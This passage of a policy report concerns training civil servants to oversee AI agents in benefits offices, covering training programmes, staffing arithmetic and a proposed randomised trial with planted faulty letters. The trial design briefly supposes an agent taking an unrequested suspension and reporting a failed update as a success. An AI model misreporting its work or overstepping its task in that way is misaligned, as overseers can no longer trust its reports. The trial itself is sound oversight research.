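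Courses in other countries vary more in length than in purpose. The OECD's *Building an AI‑ready public workforce* describes a one-hour online module at the French health insurance fund, a four-hour course in Germany built around specific uses, and an Austrian certificate for eight days of training on AI, digital or data topics over three years. It gives no results for any of them. It also divides the workforce into general employees, leaders and technical specialists, and lists separate skills for each. A caseworker who oversees an agent would count as a general employee and so, according to the report, would need "critical thinking and independent judgement". The caseworker also needs to know how to stop the agent.

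Apolitical runs a larger international programme, the Government AI Campus, with funding from Google's charitable arm and the Rockefeller Foundation. Apolitical (2025) lists live courses in 11 languages, including Arabic, Indonesian, Japanese and Korean, so officials in much of Africa, Asia and Latin America can take them. By June 2025, more than 4,000 public servants worldwide had used its free self-assessment. Apolitical's *Gov AI Campus in Action* (2025) reports that only 37% of officials who help deliver AI projects say they have a plan for improving their knowledge and skills. These figures are some evidence of demand for training, which Apolitical sells, but they don't measure what anyone has learned from it.

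### Whether staff can use what they learn

In the Digital Excellence Programme, 74% of participants agreed that they had received new information, but only 45% agreed that they had been able to practise it during their work. Participants also asked for more practical examples and a newer AI module, since the existing one dated from 2023.

The OECD advises tailoring training to people's work, and reports that trainer-led courses are more effective than self-paced ones. The second finding comes from a review of management training, so the advantage may be different for AI. If it holds, self-paced courses, which are the cheapest to offer to a whole civil service, are also among the least effective.

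Even a good course may not be enough if staff have no time to check the agents' work. For *Oversight Structures for Agentic AI in Public-Sector Organizations*, Schmitz, Rystrøm and Batzner (2025) interviewed six officials from six German federal, state and municipal agencies. The officials said that colleagues outside digital units generally had few digital skills and a very heavy workload, and so tended to see extra duties, such as overseeing an imperfect tool, as a burden.

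The way these agencies approve software makes continuous oversight harder. Separate units for data protection, cyber-security and accessibility examine a project when it starts, takes in new kinds of data or reaches a new stage. Most interviewees did not describe anyone supervising a project after its approval. That may be adequate for a program that does the same thing every day, but an agent can meet a new obstacle at any time. Schmitz and colleagues conclude that some of the supervision has to move to the departments whose work the agent does.

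Six people are too few to represent German officials or those of other governments. Schmitz also recruited them from a certificate course on AI that he coordinated, so they probably knew and cared more about the subject than most officials. This makes their complaints more interesting, because even after taking a course they described workload and organisation as obstacles. Some reported better results from teams that brought technical, legal and operational staff together during a project.

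Rudolf Rojas, the US Department of Agriculture official who called keeping a human in the loop "untenable", was talking about the same shortage. He wanted agents to run without a person only where an agency had a strong framework for managing risk and had analysed and protected its networks. Ajay Phogat, of Customs and Border Protection, compared using AI to giving a gun to a child and argued that "you are still responsible for the consequences". Both can be right, because an agency with too few people to check an agent's work is still responsible for that work. It should then give the agent less to do.

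Staffing limits what training can achieve, as a rough calculation shows. Suppose an agent writes 10,000 letters a month and 100 are wrong. Each checker has 130 hours a month and takes four minutes per letter, so can check 1,950 letters. The table shows how many wrong letters the office would stop if letters reached the checkers in no particular order.

| Number of checkers | If they recognise 60% of errors | If they recognise 80% |
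|---|---|---|
| 2 | 23 | 31 |
| 3 | 35 | 47 |
| 4 | 47 | 62 |

With two checkers, even an excellent course that raised recognition from 60% to 80% would stop only another 8 wrong letters a month. Hiring a third checker and training nobody would stop another 12. The course is far cheaper than a salary, so the office should still run it if it works. But telling the two checkers to be more careful can't make up for a missing third, because most of the wrong letters never reach them, and choosing which letters to check would help more.

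Agents also free up time that an office could spend on oversight. Finland's social security institution, Kela, estimates that using AI to sort and process the documents attached to benefit claims saves 38 years of full-time work each year, according to the OECD. An office that saves this much time could assign some of it to checking before the finance department claims it all. Natalie Buda Smith, director of digital strategy at the Library of Congress, told the conference where Rojas spoke that more staff take part in AI experiments when these are part of their normal work instead of an extra duty. Staff may also be more likely to take part in oversight if it is part of their normal work.

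PoliticsHome's *Nearly Half Of Civil Servants Doubt They Will Get Proper Training* (2025) reports a survey by the trade union Prospect in which 49% of British civil servants were not confident that they would get the training they needed to use AI effectively. Prospect ran the survey before AI for All began. The answers show that civil servants want training, but not which kind would help.

### A trial that would settle the question in one department

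A large benefits department could test for itself whether a short course improves oversight. Imperial College London's *From Theory to Practice* recommends randomised methods for evaluating AI in government where feasible, and notes that the data AI systems produce can make trials cheaper. The department's software already records which letters each caseworker approves and rejects, so most of the measuring would be automatic.

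The department would divide its teams at random into three groups. One would take a standard half-day AI literacy course. Another would spend a half-day practising on faulty work. The third would carry on as before until the trial ended, then take whichever course had done better. Assigning whole teams makes sense because people who sit together share tips, such as how to open the action log.

All three groups would then do their normal work. Over a month in which a caseworker reviews about 1,200 letters, the software would slip in 36 from closed cases where experts have agreed on the right answer. Twelve would contain a planted error and 24 would be correct. The 36 should cover the department's real case types and include actions as well as text, such as a suspension that nobody asked for or an update that failed although the agent reported success. As in the half-day exercise, some errors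 should be of a kind that staff have not practised spotting, and some correct letters should look surprising.

Planting the cases in the normal queue has three advantages over an exam. Errors stay rare, as they are in real work. If 1% of the agent's own letters are wrong, the planted ones raise the share to about 2%, whereas in experiments it is commonly about half. Caseworkers are as tired and rushed as usual. They also don't have to fill in a final survey, so the department should lose far fewer participants than the Digital Excellence trial did.

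The main result would be each caseworker's oversight quality on the planted cases. The department should also publish the share of wrong letters that caseworkers stopped and the share of correct letters they blocked, so that readers can tell whether caseworkers got better at spotting wrong letters or just blocked more letters. It should record how many minutes they spent on each letter and whether they opened the log.

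The department can estimate in advance how many people it needs. Suppose caseworkers' true scores vary with a standard deviation of 0.15, and that without training they stop about 60% of wrong letters and block 10% of right ones. Scoring each person on only 12 wrong letters and 24 right ones adds some luck:

$$\sigma=\sqrt{0.15^2+\frac{0.6\times0.4}{12}+\frac{0.1\times0.9}{24}}\approx 0.215$$

For an 80% chance of detecting a gain of 0.10, the usual formula gives

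$$n=\frac{16\times0.215^2}{0.10^2}\approx 74$$

people in each group. Members of a team tend to resemble each other, so assigning whole teams requires more people. With teams of ten and a modest resemblance (a correlation of 0.05), the number rises by 45% to about 107. Twelve teams in each group, or 360 caseworkers in all, would leave some room for people who change jobs.

The department would test everyone in the month before the courses, in the month after them, and again six months later. The last test matters most, because a course that people forget within six months is a poor investment even if it works well at first. The department should use new planted cases each time and shuffle them among the groups, so that no group gets an easier set.

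Caseworkers should know that the department sometimes plants cases, but not when. Managers shouldn't see individual scores, because people who feared for their jobs might reject everything. Caseworkers should get no feedback until the trial ends, because feedback on planted errors may improve detection and make the difference between the courses harder to see. The software must hold every planted letter after approval. At four minutes a letter, the planted cases would take each person about two and a half hours in each month of testing.

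To test whether an official would stop a runaway agent in time, which planted letters can't show, the department could adapt a Federation of American Scientists proposal for a different kind of AI course. Under that proposal, an independent assessor would score each learner during a live demonstration. Here, the assessor could watch a caseworker try to halt a test agent and identify the claimants it had already affected, without knowing which course she had taken.

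The department should also ask everyone how confident they are at overseeing the agent, using questions like those in the big programmes. If the more confident caseworkers caught more errors without blocking more good letters, other governments could treat the confidence surveys they already have as some evidence that their training works. If not, those governments would have reason to stop using confidence as a measure of success.

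One department's result would apply most directly to its own agent and kind of work. The supplier might also replace the model halfway through. The comparison would still be fair, because all three groups would get the new model on the same day, but the results after six months would concern a different agent from the one the courses described. A department deciding whether to pay for the course again next year may find those results more useful than results for the original agent.
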